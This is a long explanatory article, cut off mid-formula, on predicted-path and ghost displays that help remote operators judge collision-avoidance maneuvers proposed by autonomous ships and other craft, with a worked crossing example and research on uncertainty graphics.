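# Predicted-path and ghost-trajectory displays for checking an autonomous system's proposed maneuvers

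## What a predicted-path display is and what the operator decides

A predicted-path display shows an operator the proposed maneuver of an autonomous ship, aircraft, vehicle or robot before the craft carries it out. Over a chart, radar picture or camera view, it draws either a line marking the predicted path or a series of "ghosts", which are copies of the craft's symbol at its predicted positions at stated future times. The operator supervises the craft without steering it, often from a distant control room, and can approve, change or reject the maneuver. That decision depends on validation, the operator's judgment of whether the maneuver is good enough to carry out.

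An operator on shore is supervising several unmanned ships when an alarm calls her to one she was not watching. The radar picture shows her ship at the center and another vessel approaching from ahead. A line runs from her ship's symbol and bends to the right, showing the ship's predicted path over the next 18 minutes in three six-minute steps. Beside the line are the letters "GW", for give way, and a panel on the left shows the next action, a 12-degree turn to starboard. She has about a minute to check the maneuver. The screen is a concept drawing from *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023); the alarm and the one-minute limit are added for illustration.

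A minute is short but not unreasonable. *OICNW 3 2J*, a maritime academy's assessment sheet, gives a student one minute to find a course that clears every vessel by a set distance, with at least ten vessels within 12 miles on the radar. The student is already at the radar and knows the task, but the remote operator must first work out what is happening and what the automation has been doing about it. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, a paper on air traffic management, warns that this may take longer than handling the situation without automation.

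### The steps of the judgment

In that minute, the operator has to find the hazard, see the maneuver the system proposes, check its path against land, traffic and rules, and then respond.

To judge a proposed path, the operator first needs to know which hazard it is meant to avoid. Van de Merwe and colleagues color the oncoming ship red because its closest point of approach (the smallest predicted distance between the two ships) is below the limit, and they color another vessel relevant to the turn orange. They put these colors in a second layer of information, on top of the path line, reasoning that a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision and looks at the analysis afterwards. That seems right for someone who has been monitoring the ship. But someone who has just sat down, with only the first layer on, must pick out the dangerous vessel from the traffic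 herself, and could approve a path that looks good but avoids the wrong vessel.

The line and the panel show the intended maneuver directly, but checking it is harder. At 12 knots a ship covers 1.2 nautical miles in six minutes, so a 12-degree turn carries it about a quarter of a mile off its old track. Whether that is enough depends on how far away the other ship is and how fast the two are closing. The COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, also require that, where circumstances allow, a change of course be large enough for the other ship to notice readily, by eye or on radar. A navigator could fairly reject a 12-degree turn on that ground alone, even if the predicted path is clear.

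The operator also needs to know what the system has missed. The third and fullest layer in the concept puts a green circle around every vessel that the system has identified and lists the state of the system's sensors. An echo without a circle would be a ship that the plan ignores. The designers identified these needs through a task analysis, described in van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, that drew on observations of and interviews with 11 navigators.

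The operator can then approve or reject the proposed maneuver quickly. Changing it, for example from 12 degrees to 30, takes longer because the new path needs the same checks as the old one.

Each answer can be right or wrong, and the two kinds of mistake differ. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, sort the outcomes in the terms of signal detection theory, a standard way of scoring yes-or-no judgments:

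| | Operator accepts | Operator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **The plan is sound** | Hit (proper use) | Miss (disuse) |
| **The plan is flawed** | False alarm (misuse) | Correct rejection, provided that the operator's own correction is sound |

The proviso in the last cell matters at sea because an operator can be right that a plan is bad and still replace it with something worse, which Chen and colleagues count as a separate error. The table also shows why the share of plans that operators accept is a poor measure of a display, since someone who approves everything gets every possible hit and every possible false alarm. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated proposal without enough checking, produces the errors in the lower left cell, and a display that made bad plans look convincing would produce more of them. Chen and colleagues accordingly do not expect a more open display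 to raise trust, because seeing more of an unreliable system should make a person trust it less.

### Approval and objection

The effect of the operator's answer depends on the default the designers chose. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced a scale of levels of automation, and two adjacent levels show the difference. In the version printed by SKYbrary, an aviation safety library, the computer at level 5 carries out its recommendation if the person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the recommendation and acts if there is no veto.

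The two screens could look identical, but the operator's silence has opposite meanings. At level 5, silence means no. If the operator is still thinking when the minute runs out, the ship holds its present course, which in the scene above is a collision course with the other vessel, unless the designers have provided a fallback such as slowing down. Requiring approval is therefore not automatically the cautious choice.

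At level 6, the system treats an operator's silence as consent. But an operator may be silent because they have checked the path and accept it, are still checking it, are looking at a different ship, or have lost the data link and never saw the proposal. The system can't distinguish these cases, and its log records an unopposed maneuver in each. A slow or confusing display delays maneuvers under the approval rule, but under the objection rule it lets through maneuvers that nobody has examined.

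The ship concept is closer to the second arrangement. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe a system that is about to start its turn and a supervisor who monitors, assists and takes over when necessary.

### Awareness, transparency and explanation

Researchers usually call what the operator needs to know situation awareness. The standard account, published by Mica Endsley in 1995, has three levels, each building on the one below it. Level 1 is perceiving what is there, such as the oncoming ship, the coast and the line. Level 2 is understanding what these mean together, for instance that the two ships are meeting head-on and that both should turn to starboard. Level 3 is projecting what will happen next. A predicted path provides part of level 3, since it shows the operator where the ship should be in 12 minutes without her having to calculate it. It helps much less with level 2, because she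 can see where the ship is going without understanding why.

Transparency is a property of the display, not of the operator. A transparent display shows what the system perceives, what it has decided and what it plans to do, as the red ship and the bending line do here. An explanation adds the reasons, as in "Turning to starboard because the vessel ahead is on a reciprocal course, and not slowing down because that alone would leave too little room." This explanation is contrastive because it includes the alternative the system rejected.

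Some papers draw the boundary elsewhere. Van de Merwe and colleagues count the reasons as part of transparency, which they define as covering what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Chen and colleagues also include the reasons but give them their own level. The first level of their model gives the operator the system's state, goals and proposed actions, the second its reasoning and the constraints it considered, and the third its forecast of the outcome, with the uncertainty. These levels are easy to confuse with Endsley's, which are cumulative, but they are separate aspects that a designer can include or leave out. Chen and colleagues suggest that in a time-sensitive situation the operator may be able to make a sufficiently informed decision from the proposed action and the projected outcome, without the reasoning.

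That suggestion nearly specifies a predicted-path display, because a single line on the display shows both the action and its expected result. Chen and colleagues offer it as an example when discussing their model, without experimental support. The COLREGs case above gives some reason for doubt, because whether a 12-degree turn is reasonable may depend on why the system did not choose 30 degrees.

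### What the drawing looks like on other craft

An air traffic controller's screen shows each aircraft as a symbol, seen from above. When a tool finds two aircraft converging, it can add a second route for one of them that bends away and rejoins the original further on, and the controller judges that route against the rest of the traffic. This view shows a turn well, but a proposed climb doesn't change the line, so the new height has to appear as a number or in a side view. An undated SKYbrary article placed the decision aids then reaching controllers at automation levels 2 to 5, from a list of alternatives up to a single recommendation that waits for approval, and said cockpit autopilots had long gone further.

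The nearest case for drones is a mixed convoy. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of three research programs, describes RoboLeader, a software agent that recommends route changes to a person guiding robotic vehicles through a simulated environment. The operator's screen has a map with the route in the upper center, a window for RoboLeader's messages, and camera pictures from a drone and from ground vehicles. In the barest version of the experiment, RoboLeader only notified the operator that it recommended a change. The review also makes the best case for showing the reasons for a route. Suppose a plan respects three constraints, and the operator knows from an intelligence report the agent lacks that one of them no longer matters. The route looks sensible on the map, so the operator needs the list of constraints to see that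 a better route exists.

Displays for remotely assisted cars draw the proposed path on a camera view. A driverless car that has stopped behind a delivery van might send a remote assistant its camera picture with a ribbon drawn along the road, across the center line, past the van and back. Much of what the assistant has to check isn't shown by the ribbon, such as whether the van is about to pull away or whether someone may step out from behind it. Because the car is already stopped, a lack of response from the assistant mostly just delays it, which is not true of the ship.

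For a robot arm, the display can show a see-through copy of the whole arm in the position the real one will reach. Displays for mobile robots do not always show a path. The 2018 review also covers a transparency display for a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. Rather than centering on a predicted path, this display uses icons to show the current plan, the main reason for it and the expected outcome.

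### Where the displays came from

Predicted-path displays are older than autonomous craft. Warner (1969), in *A Fundamental Study of Predictive Display Systems*, a report for NASA, traces the idea to Ziebolz and Paynter in 1953 and to Kelley's work from 1960 on. They modeled the vehicle on an analog computer, loaded the model with the vehicle's present state and ran it repeatedly, much faster than real time. The operator saw the output as a continuous path or as one or more separate points, much like the line and the ghosts in current displays.

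Warner sorted the displays by the control input that the model assumes. On-line prediction assumes that the pilot will keep doing what he is doing now. Off-line prediction assumes that the control input will change. Exploratory prediction, a special case of off-line prediction, lets the pilot try an input on the model and send it to the vehicle once he likes the result. In supervisory prediction, an automatic controller runs the vehicle, the computer also models that controller, and a person monitors and may adjust it. The ship in the opening scene, more than half a century later, is an example of supervisory prediction.

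Warner's own experiment compared exploratory prediction, on-line prediction and an ordinary display in a task where people had to bring a simple simulated mass to a target state in the least time. People performed at nearly the same level with either kind of prediction. With the ordinary display, their results varied more and generally got worse the further ahead they had to predict in their heads. This is decent evidence that prediction helps people steer, but the experiment left out supervisory prediction and did not test whether prediction helps people catch a machine's mistake.

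Most later work had the same slant because it was meant to solve the problem of delay. Under water, a signal takes T seconds to travel and a slow-scan camera takes S seconds to build its picture. The operator therefore sees the vehicle's surroundings T + S seconds late, and her command takes another T seconds to arrive, for a total delay of 2T + S. Verplank (1978), in *Display aids for remote control of untethered undersea vehicles*, proposed laying a predictor over the delayed picture and reported good control in simulations where control was otherwise practically impossible. Sheridan (1984) described a computer model of a manipulator, drawn over the video where the real one would appear after the delay. For delays of one to three seconds, he reported reductions in completion time of "50-150 percent", which presumably describes gains in speed, since no time can shrink by more than 100 percent.

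Bejczy, Kim and Venema developed the best-known version at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and described it in *The phantom robot* (1990). It overlaid a detailed graphic of a robot arm on the camera view of the real arm. The operator moved the phantom, which responded at once, and the real arm followed after the delay. In a preliminary experiment with a simple tapping task, the display significantly improved performance during free motion when the delay was long. *The phantom robot* adds that general three-dimensional tasks appeared to need two views or a stereoscopic picture, because a flat overlay hides depth.

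Ships had their own version in the trial maneuver, a function of the automatic radar plotting aid, which tracks other vessels and calculates their courses. By November 1985, the U.S. Coast Guard's *Navigation and Vessel Inspection Circular No. 11-85* (1985) was giving inspectors guidance on rules that required ships to carry the equipment. The performance standard, which FindLaw reproduces, requires the radar to simulate the effect of the ship's own maneuver on all tracked targets while continuing to update their data. In the dynamic form, described in a Furuno radar manual on ManualsOnline, the navigator enters a course, a speed and the time until the maneuver starts. The radar then plots the future positions of the navigator's ship and the others at one-minute intervals, assuming the other ships keep their course and speed.

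A navigator on a ship's bridge sees almost the same display as an operator in a remote control center, but she proposes the course herself and the machine works out the consequences. She knows what the course is meant to achieve, so she only has to check whether it works. The remote operator is checking a maneuver the machine proposed, and must also infer its purpose from the displayed line.

Regulators also recognized early that operators could mistake a simulated future for the current situation. The older standard lets a navigator start the simulation with a spring-loaded switch or a function key, and requires the display to positively identify it as a simulation. The International Maritime Organization's *Adopción de las normas de funcionamiento revisadas del equipo de radar* (2004), the Spanish text of a later radar standard, keeps that safeguard. It also calls for a countdown to the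 maneuver and for the simulation to include the ship's own dynamic characteristics, because a large ship takes time to respond to the helm.

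## How the path and its ghosts are calculated and drawn

In a trial maneuver, the navigator chooses a course and the radar calculates where it leads. An autonomous ship's planner does both. It locates the other vessels, predicts where they will go, simulates several dozen maneuvers of its own ship, scores each one and sends the best to the display. It repeats this every few seconds, so the line on the screen may move. An error at any step carries through to the displayed path, usually with no visible sign.

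*Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection* (Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro, 2016) describes a planner simple enough to follow by hand. Researchers have since used the planner widely, and *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a supervisor's display built on it.

### Building the candidates

The planner starts from a list of the other vessels' positions and velocities. This data can come from radar, cameras, laser rangefinders and AIS, the radio system on which ships broadcast their positions. The planner also needs a chart of fixed hazards, the planned route, its own ship's position and speed, and estimates of the wind and current.

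It then has to predict where each of the other vessels will go. The simplest prediction is a straight line from the last measured position at the last measured speed, which Johansen and colleagues use by default. This ignores anything the other crew might decide to do, including turning to keep clear. The review *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) points out that incomplete observations and the choices open to other ships can make several futures plausible. Some planners try to anticipate those choices. *COLREG-RRT* describes one that simulates its own ship and the others together, because any vessel's movement can affect the rest.

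Johansen and colleagues' planner varies its own ship's course and speed. It can offset the autopilot's course by up to 90 degrees to port or starboard in steps of 15, which gives 13 choices including no offset. It can also keep the normal speed, go slow ahead, stop the engine or order full reverse. Together these give 13 × 4 = 52 candidate maneuvers, one of which is to carry on as before. A simulator runs each one forward much faster than real time, using a model of the ship's inertia, the water's resistance, the steering, and the push of wind and current. Allowing one change of command partway through would raise the number of candidates to 52², or 2,704.

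Each candidate therefore shows where the ship would go if it held a single command for the whole prediction. The planner isn't bound to that command, because it chooses again every five seconds. Jose and colleagues acknowledge that their trajectories represent immediate decision steps, not complex long-term maneuvers, and they add a return to the original route to make the prediction more realistic. An operator who approves the line is approving its first few seconds and whatever the planner chooses next.

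### Choosing the cheapest

The planner gives each candidate a hazard score, and the lowest score wins. In slightly simplified notation, the score is

H = max(C × R + κ × μ) + f + g

The "max" means that the planner looks at every other vessel at every moment of the prediction and keeps the single worst value. Inside the brackets, R is the collision risk:

R = (1/t^p) × (d_safe/d)^q when d is no more than d_safe, and 0 otherwise

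Here t is the time from now, d is the predicted distance between the ships and d_safe is the distance the designers consider safe. With the typical values p = 1 and q = 4, halving the distance makes the risk 16 times as large, and doubling the time until an event halves its weight. Later events count less because predictions get worse further into the future and because there is still time to act. C is the cost of a collision and grows with the square of the relative speed, as kinetic energy does. The term μ is 1 if the candidate breaks the COLREGs rules for head-on or crossing meetings and 0 otherwise, and κ sets how much a breach matters.

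Outside the brackets, f penalizes departures from the planned speed and course and changes from the previous command. It penalizes turns to port more than turns to starboard, in line with the rules. The last term, g, penalizes running aground. Jose and colleagues restate the score as a plain sum of seven costs: collision risk, rule compliance, "transition" costs, departures from the autopilot's speed and course, and changes from the previous speed and course. This lets software identify the cost on which the winner most clearly beats an alternative, which is how they generate contrastive explanations.

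The line doesn't show the operator some consequences of the arithmetic. The risk drops to zero beyond d_safe, so leaving more room doesn't improve a candidate's score, although a cautious navigator might want it. Because limits enter the score as penalties, the planner can return the least bad option even when a collision seems unavoidable. There is therefore always a path to draw, and the best of 52 bad candidates is drawn the same way as the best of 52 good ones. The line also doesn't show how close the second-best score was, or whether different weights would have reversed the order. Johansen and colleagues call the choice of weights critically important and say it involves economic, ethical and legal considerations as well as technical ones.

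One of their simulations shows how this could surprise an operator. Two ships meet head-on, which normally calls for both to turn to starboard, but the planner turns its ship to port. The ships are far enough apart that the planner doesn't apply the rule, and turning to port keeps its ship closer to the route and avoids a grounding hazard. The maneuver is reasonable by the planner's criteria, but an operator who sees only the predicted path turning to port has good reason to reject it.

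### When the plan changes

The planner recalculates every five seconds so that it can respond to new measurements. It does this 12 times during the minute the operator has to judge the proposal, so the path she checked may not be the one on the screen when she presses the button. The planner penalizes changes to its previous command to keep the ship's behavior predictable. This should also make the displayed path change less, but it doesn't stop the path from changing. In a simulation with one ship overtaking and another crossing, the basic planner would have produced repeated course changes and what Johansen and colleagues describe as a very unpredictable path. When they also simulated the turns that the other ships might make under the COLREGs, the planner slowed the ship for a while and then made a single turn.

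Jose and colleagues give the operator more notice by running the planner on the ships' predicted positions. Their software moves all the ships forward by five simulated seconds, reruns the planner, and repeats until the planner first departs from the autopilot's course or speed. It stops earlier if it reaches a time limit beyond which the predicted positions are less reliable. The operator then sees in advance a maneuver that the system is expected to propose, but the display depends on a longer prediction.

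### A worked crossing

The standard measure of a close pass needs only two quantities. Let r be the other ship's position relative to one's own, and v its relative velocity. After a time t the other ship is at r + vt, and its distance is smallest at

TCPA = −(r·v)/|v|²

CPA = |r + v·TCPA|

A negative TCPA means that the ships are already moving apart.

Suppose one's own ship is steering north at 12 knots, and another ship 4 nautical miles to the east and 4 to the north is steering west at 12 knots. With the east component first, r = (4, 4) and v = (−12, −12). Then r·v = −96 and |v|² = 288, so TCPA is 20 minutes and CPA is zero, which means the ships will collide.

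Own ship must give way because the other ship is on its starboard side. If own ship turns 30 degrees to starboard at once and keeps its speed, the relative velocity becomes (−18, −10.4), and the CPA is 1.46 miles after 15.8 minutes. A 15-degree turn would give only 0.74 miles, and a 45-degree turn would give 2.16. With a safe distance of one mile, and ignoring the rule penalties, a planner like the one above would normally choose 30 degrees as the smallest turn that clears the limit. A 30-degree turn to port also gives 1.46 miles, but it takes own ship across the other's bow. Because both turns give the same CPA distance, the extra penalty for turning to port decides between them.

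On a chart, the sound maneuver looks alarming, because the two predicted paths still cross. The other ship reaches the crossing point after 8.5 minutes and one's own ship after 23.1 minutes, which is 14.6 minutes later. A plain line contains no time, so an operator would see two lines meeting, as they would in a collision. Ghosts drawn at equal times show that the other ship has long gone. The distances between matching ghosts, in nautical miles, are as follows:

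| Minutes from now | Hold course | Turn 30° to starboard | Same turn, other ship really at 6 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.96 | 3.69 | 4.08 |
| 12 | 2.26 | 1.96 | 2.50 |
| 18 | 0.57 | 1.65 | 0.97 |
| 24 | 1.13 | 3.20 | 0.82 |
| **CPA** | **0 at 20.0 min** | **1.46 at 15.8 min** | **0.41 at 21.3 min** |

Ghosts can also mislead, because they show the ships' predicted positions only at intervals. In the first column the ships collide, yet no pair of matching ghosts is closer than about half a mile. Adding a pair of ghosts at the TCPA would show the ships at their closest approach.

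The last column is more worrying because the turn itself creates the danger. If the other ship is really doing 6 knots, the turn brings the CPA down to 0.41 miles, whereas she would have passed 1.79 miles away had one's own ship held her course. The paths on the chart are the same as before, since a wrong speed changes only when the other ship reaches each point. The ghosts would be in the wrong places but would look just as precise as correct ones.

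### Ways to draw time

Dots are the smallest addition to a plain line. Jose and colleagues give each ship's dots their own color and space them in proportion to the ship's speed, so a fast ship's dots are further apart. The operator can see at a glance which ships are moving fast, but to find out how close two ships will come, she has to count to the same dot on both paths.

Ghosts drawn in the shape of the ship also show its heading. Benedict, Schaub and colleagues (2021) describe a planning tool that simulates a ship's motion on an electronic chart and draws black outlines of the hull at regular intervals. In an example from Port Technology (2019), the tool shows six minutes of the predicted path of a cruise ship, the *Royal Princess*, with an outline for every minute. The outlines matter most in harbor, where a long ship may swing or slide sideways, and a line tracing the path of its center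 would not show whether the stern clears the quay.

For a crossing at sea, ghosts of the operator's own ship are of little use without ghosts of the other ships at the same times. The screen soon fills up, since drawing the ship and ten others at three future times produces 33 ghosts, which the operator has to match up. A designer can limit the ghosts to the vessels that matter, but then the system chooses those vessels, and the operator is supposed to be checking that system.

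Playback avoids the clutter by showing one moment at a time. Benedict and colleagues' tool has a slider that moves the ship along the predicted track, while side panels show its status at that point. An operator can drag the slider to the moment of closest approach and look at the gap directly. This takes time, because she has to search for that moment and remember what she saw on the way. Playback therefore suits someone planning a port arrival better than someone with a minute to answer.

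An aircraft can miss a required time while staying exactly on its planned path, so a display may need to show timing directly. Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019), in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, reproduce a design by Schmidt that puts a box around the aircraft, colored blue if early and magenta if late. Performance was slightly better with graphics than with text.

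A line drawn ahead of a ship may show where its current steering commands lead rather than a planned maneuver. *Fast Time Simulation for Prediction of Fuel Consumption and Emissions* describes a prediction of this kind, which covers up to 24 minutes and is updated every second. In Warner's terms, this is on-line prediction. Until an autonomous ship begins its turn, such a line would point straight ahead while the proposed maneuver curves away, so a screen that shows both must make clear which is which.

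### Ways to draw uncertainty

Widening a single predicted path into a band or cone shows that the prediction is uncertain. The best evidence on how people read such shapes comes from hurricane forecasts. The National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* defines the cone as the probable track of the storm's center. Forecasters place circles along the predicted track, each large enough to contain two-thirds of the agency's forecast errors over five years, and the cone is the area the circles sweep out. The agency's Atlantic circles for 2026 have a radius of 25 nautical miles at 12 hours and 200 at 120 hours. The cone widens because forecasts are less accurate further ahead, and its width doesn't depend on the storm's size.

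Many people misread the cone in hurricane forecasts. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, showed students either a cone or a set of separate possible tracks. Of those who saw the cone, 70% said that the display showed the hurricane getting larger, compared with 39% of those who saw the tracks. The cone widens to show that forecasters become less certain of the path over time, but only 39% of the cone group said that the display showed this, compared with 53% of the tracks group.

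People also misread the edge of the cone. In University of Miami's *Cone of uncertainty graphic to feature more information* (2024), the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy calls it dangerous to think that people inside the cone are in trouble and people outside it are fine. The circles that form the cone are sized so that about a third of past errors fall outside them. Forecasters have responded by adding information to the graphic. In *Service Change Notice 26-27* (2026), the National Weather Service announced that the standard version would also show inland wind watches and warnings from about May 15, 2026.

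Separate tracks avoid the false edge but draw attention to the individual lines. In a second experiment, Padilla and colleagues asked 43 students which of two oil rigs would suffer more damage. The better answer was always the rig nearer the center of the forecast. The researchers estimated that students chose it more than 99% of the time when it lay on one of the drawn tracks, but only 64% of the time when the farther rig lay on a track instead. The lines were only a sample of possible paths, but many students treated them as the places the storm would go. Scientific American's *How to Decode a Hurricane Forecast* shows a fuller version with 15 possible paths, marked with times and drawn thicker where they are more likely. That might reduce the bias, but a thick line could just as easily attract more attention.

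The participants were mostly students in Utah, very few of whom had been through a hurricane, and they were not judging a maneuver. Navigators work with uncertain positions every day and might do better. Still, they could easily mistake a widening band around another ship's path for a growing danger zone, and assume that anywhere outside the band is safe.

A band also hides most of the error in timing, which is a weakness at sea. In the worked crossing, the error was in the other ship's speed, so the ship stayed on its line but reached each point late. The National Hurricane Center's *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic*, on trial in 2026, replaces the circles with ellipses, whose axes separately reflect how far storms have run ahead of or behind the forecast and how far they have strayed to either side. But it then joins the ellipses into one smooth cone, which hides most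 of the timing error again. For a crossing, it would be better to keep the ellipses apart and draw each one as a stretched ghost. If the other ship's speed could be anything from 6 to 12 knots, its ghost at 15.8 minutes should be a streak about 1.6 miles long, and an operator would see that the gap might close.

A more cautious method calculates where the other ship could go instead of where it will probably go. *Staying on Spec* (2026) uses reachable sets, regions containing the positions a vessel could reach by a given time, and estimates them from data for both the autonomous vessel and the other ship. If the two regions never overlap at the same moment, the pass is safe under the assumptions used to estimate them. But the regions grow with time, and in busy water they may soon overlap for nearly every maneuver, including good ones.

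Some displays mark uncertainty on the symbol rather than the path. The examples in Cha and colleagues include circles around an uncertain position and vehicles drawn fainter when their capabilities or timing are in doubt. They also review an experiment by Finger and Bisantz in which people identified targets as friendly or hostile from deliberately blurred icons, and did better with the icons alone than when the display added probabilities. An operator could see from a faint ghost that she shouldn't rely on it too much, but not whether the error is likely to lie ahead, behind or to the side.

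### The layered radar screen

The radar concept by van de Merwe and colleagues spreads this information over three layers (planned track, analysis, sensor inputs) because the designers worried that showing everything at once would overload the supervisor. The layers come from a simple model in which a person or machine acquires information, analyzes it, selects a decision, and carries it out. The display omits the last stage, which involves no further reasoning, and shows the other three in reverse order.

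The second layer colors the vessels that matter and labels them, for example "HO" for a head-on meeting and "MV" for a motor vessel. A small constraint display around one's own ship marks where it can maneuver within the next six minutes. Tables list details of the other ships and the factors used to choose a safe speed. The third layer adds an initial classification for every vessel the system has detected.

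The first layer can show only the 18 minutes covered by the track's three six-minute steps, or 3.6 miles at 12 knots. In the worked crossing, the sound turn brings the ships closest together within that time, but if the other ship is doing 6 knots, they are closest after 21.3 minutes, beyond the end of the line. A longer line would include that moment, but the predictions would be less reliable and the screen more crowded.

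Two experienced navigators took part in a workshop to check that navigators could read the screen with the layers on it. They looked at five traffic situations and said aloud how they thought the system would solve each one. The designers used their comments in the final version. A later experiment measured how the layers affected understanding, workload and speed.

### How a clean picture goes wrong

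The straight-line forecast of other ships is the most obvious weak point. Johansen and colleagues say that it is good enough in many cases but "potentially dangerous" in some. They suggest also simulating each ship 1 meter per second faster and slower, and 3 degrees to either side. In a test with several ships crossing from port, their ship stopped and waited when the planner included these extra cases, but passed between the other ships when it used the basic forecast. The extra cases only cover errors of the size the designers expected, however. The other ship in the worked crossing is about 3 meters per second slower than assumed, so a planner using them would still not have accounted for its actual speed.

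Another ship that follows the rules by turning to starboard can also move into the path that the planner had just judged clear. Johansen and colleagues can add such turns to the simulation, but they note that the planner doesn't know when the other ship will make them. Replanning corrects the path once the turn shows up in the measurements, but the operator may have already approved the old path by then.

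A hazard missing from the planner's data is harder to notice, because the display looks less cluttered without it. If the sensors miss a small boat, the planner penalizes no candidate path for hitting it, and the path it selects may run straight over the boat. The third layer of the radar concept would reveal the omission only if the boat showed up as an echo, which would then have no marker.

Shallow water is another common omission. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) calls grounding prevention relatively underexplored and notes that including shallow areas takes a lot of computing because their shapes are irregular. The original planner has a term for grounding, but the seven costs listed by Jose and colleagues do not include one. Their test scenarios also contained no grounding hazards and assumed perfect knowledge of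 the other ships' positions. Van de Merwe and colleagues likewise left grounding, weather and technical failures out of their traffic situations. These simplifications are sensible for research, but the results can't show whether an operator would notice a path that would run the ship aground.

Finally, the ship may not follow its predicted path. An autopilot can generally correct for wind and current while the ship is under way, but much less well when the ship stops or turns sharply. In one simulation by Johansen and colleagues, a ship is overtaking a slower one in a wind of 5 meters per second while two vessels approach from each side. If the prediction had left out the wind, the planner would have ordered a long stop, and an operator would have seen a ghost sitting still in open water. With wind included, stopping no longer counted as safe because the ship would drift, so the planner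 made two turns to starboard instead.

Starting the turn late has a similar effect. In the worked crossing, each minute the ship holds its course before turning reduces the CPA by about 0.07 miles, and a ten-minute delay halves it to 0.73 miles. If the system waits for approval, the predicted path should therefore begin where the ship will be when the operator's answer can take effect. A path drawn from the ship's position at the time of the alarm overstates the clearance.

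## Why a picture can beat text when time is short, and where it cannot

An operator doesn't have to see a maneuver drawn in order to judge it. The system could write "Turn 30 degrees to starboard, passing the crossing vessel 1.46 miles clear", which takes a few seconds to read. The case for drawing the path instead rests on four claims:

1. A maneuver is spatial, so an operator who reads a description of it has to rebuild the picture in her head before she can check it.
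2. A drawn path puts the plan and the hazards it must avoid in one place.
3. Checking a drawn path takes less effort than planning one.
4. People check more when checking is cheap, and skip it when it is expensive.

**Thus:** when time is short, an operator is more likely to catch a bad plan if she sees it drawn.

The written sentence tells the operator how far apart the ships will pass, which the plain line does not show. In the worked crossing, the turn is sound but looks alarming because the two predicted paths cross, while "1.46 miles clear" is reassuring and true. But the planner calculated that distance, so if it has the other ship's speed wrong, the sentence is wrong too, and the operator can only believe it or doubt it. Ghosts would also be wrong, but she could at least compare them with the radar picture as the ships move.

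### Searching a list and searching a chart

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram Is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, gave the standard account of why the same facts can be easier to use in a diagram. They called two representations informationally equivalent if a reader can infer everything in one from the other, and vice versa. The two are also computationally equivalent if she can draw the same inferences from each as quickly and easily. A list of sentences and a diagram can be informationally equivalent without being computationally equivalent. The reader has to search the list for each fact she needs, whereas a diagram groups facts by location, so the facts needed for one inference are often next to each other.

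Suppose ten vessels are near the ship. A text list of their bearings, ranges, courses and speeds contains 40 numbers, and the operator has to go through all ten vessels to find the ones that matter to a proposed turn to starboard. If the turn is drawn on a chart, she can look along the path and see what is close to it, including hazards she hadn't thought to check for, such as a shoal.

A diagram saves searching only if the reader needs to search by location. Where two paths cross, the operator has to search by time, and a plain line is no better than a list for that, and possibly worse. Ghosts help because they mark positions at particular times, so the operator can search by location again.

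### What makes a plan cheap to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets her verify the AI's answer. An account of how the AI reached the answer may be useful to its developers, but a person usually can't tell from it whether the answer is right.

The main example is a maze. Searching a maze to find out whether it has a way out can take a long time. If an AI draws a route, the viewer only has to follow the line and look for places where it goes through a wall. The effort grows with the length of the line rather than with the number of possible routes. Computer science has many problems like this, where finding a solution is slow but checking one is quick.

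To support the argument, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. By their classification, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five tasks, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. The explanation didn't let people verify the answer in the other 24, and in 21 of those the team failed to beat the better of the two alone. The team did beat both in the remaining three, but people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing.

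This pattern is striking but weaker than it looks, because Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were published. It also gives pictures only limited support, since just one of the five successes, the maze, used a drawn path. The other four were question-answering tasks with written explanations. A sentence from a trusted encyclopedia giving Einstein's birthplace settles where he was born, and no picture would do it better. An explanation seems to help when the person can use what is in front of her to check the claim. A drawing is better for checking a path past a shoal, though words may work better for other claims.

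Checking a route drawn through the maze is quick, but it tests only that route. If the route goes through a wall, it is bad, but the maze may still have a way out. Likewise, an operator who sees the predicted path cross a shoal knows she should reject it, but she still has to find a better maneuver.

Fok and Weld then imagine that the maze has three exits and the person must say which is nearest. The AI names one and draws the route to it. They conjecture that this would help very little, because she can see that the route works but would have to solve the rest of the maze to know whether another exit is nearer. They suggest that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help, because she could then compare the routes. They did not test either prediction, and comparing the routes requires her to trust that each is the shortest to its exit.

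A drawn path can help a ship's operator check whether a maneuver is clear, but not whether it is a good choice. In the worked crossing, slowing to 6 knots would also avoid the collision. If the ship could slow at once, the other vessel would pass 1.79 miles away, farther than with the 30-degree turn. The line for the turn doesn't show this option, and the planner may have ranked the turn higher only because its weights penalize a change of speed more heavily. Drawing the two or three best candidates would let the operator compare them. A constraint display, which marks all the safe and unsafe maneuvers, would show more but make the screen busier.

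A maze also differs from the sea in that its walls don't move. Fok and Weld note that chance limits how far anyone can verify a recommendation about the future. An operator can check a path against a charted rock almost as surely as a line against a maze wall. She can check it against another vessel only if that vessel's predicted path is right, which depends partly on what its crew decides.

The benefit of checking also depends on what the operator does after she rejects a plan. Say that a share *a* of the proposals is sound, that she recognizes every bad one, and that she then finds a good maneuver herself with probability *h*. The share of good outcomes is

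a + (1 − a) × h

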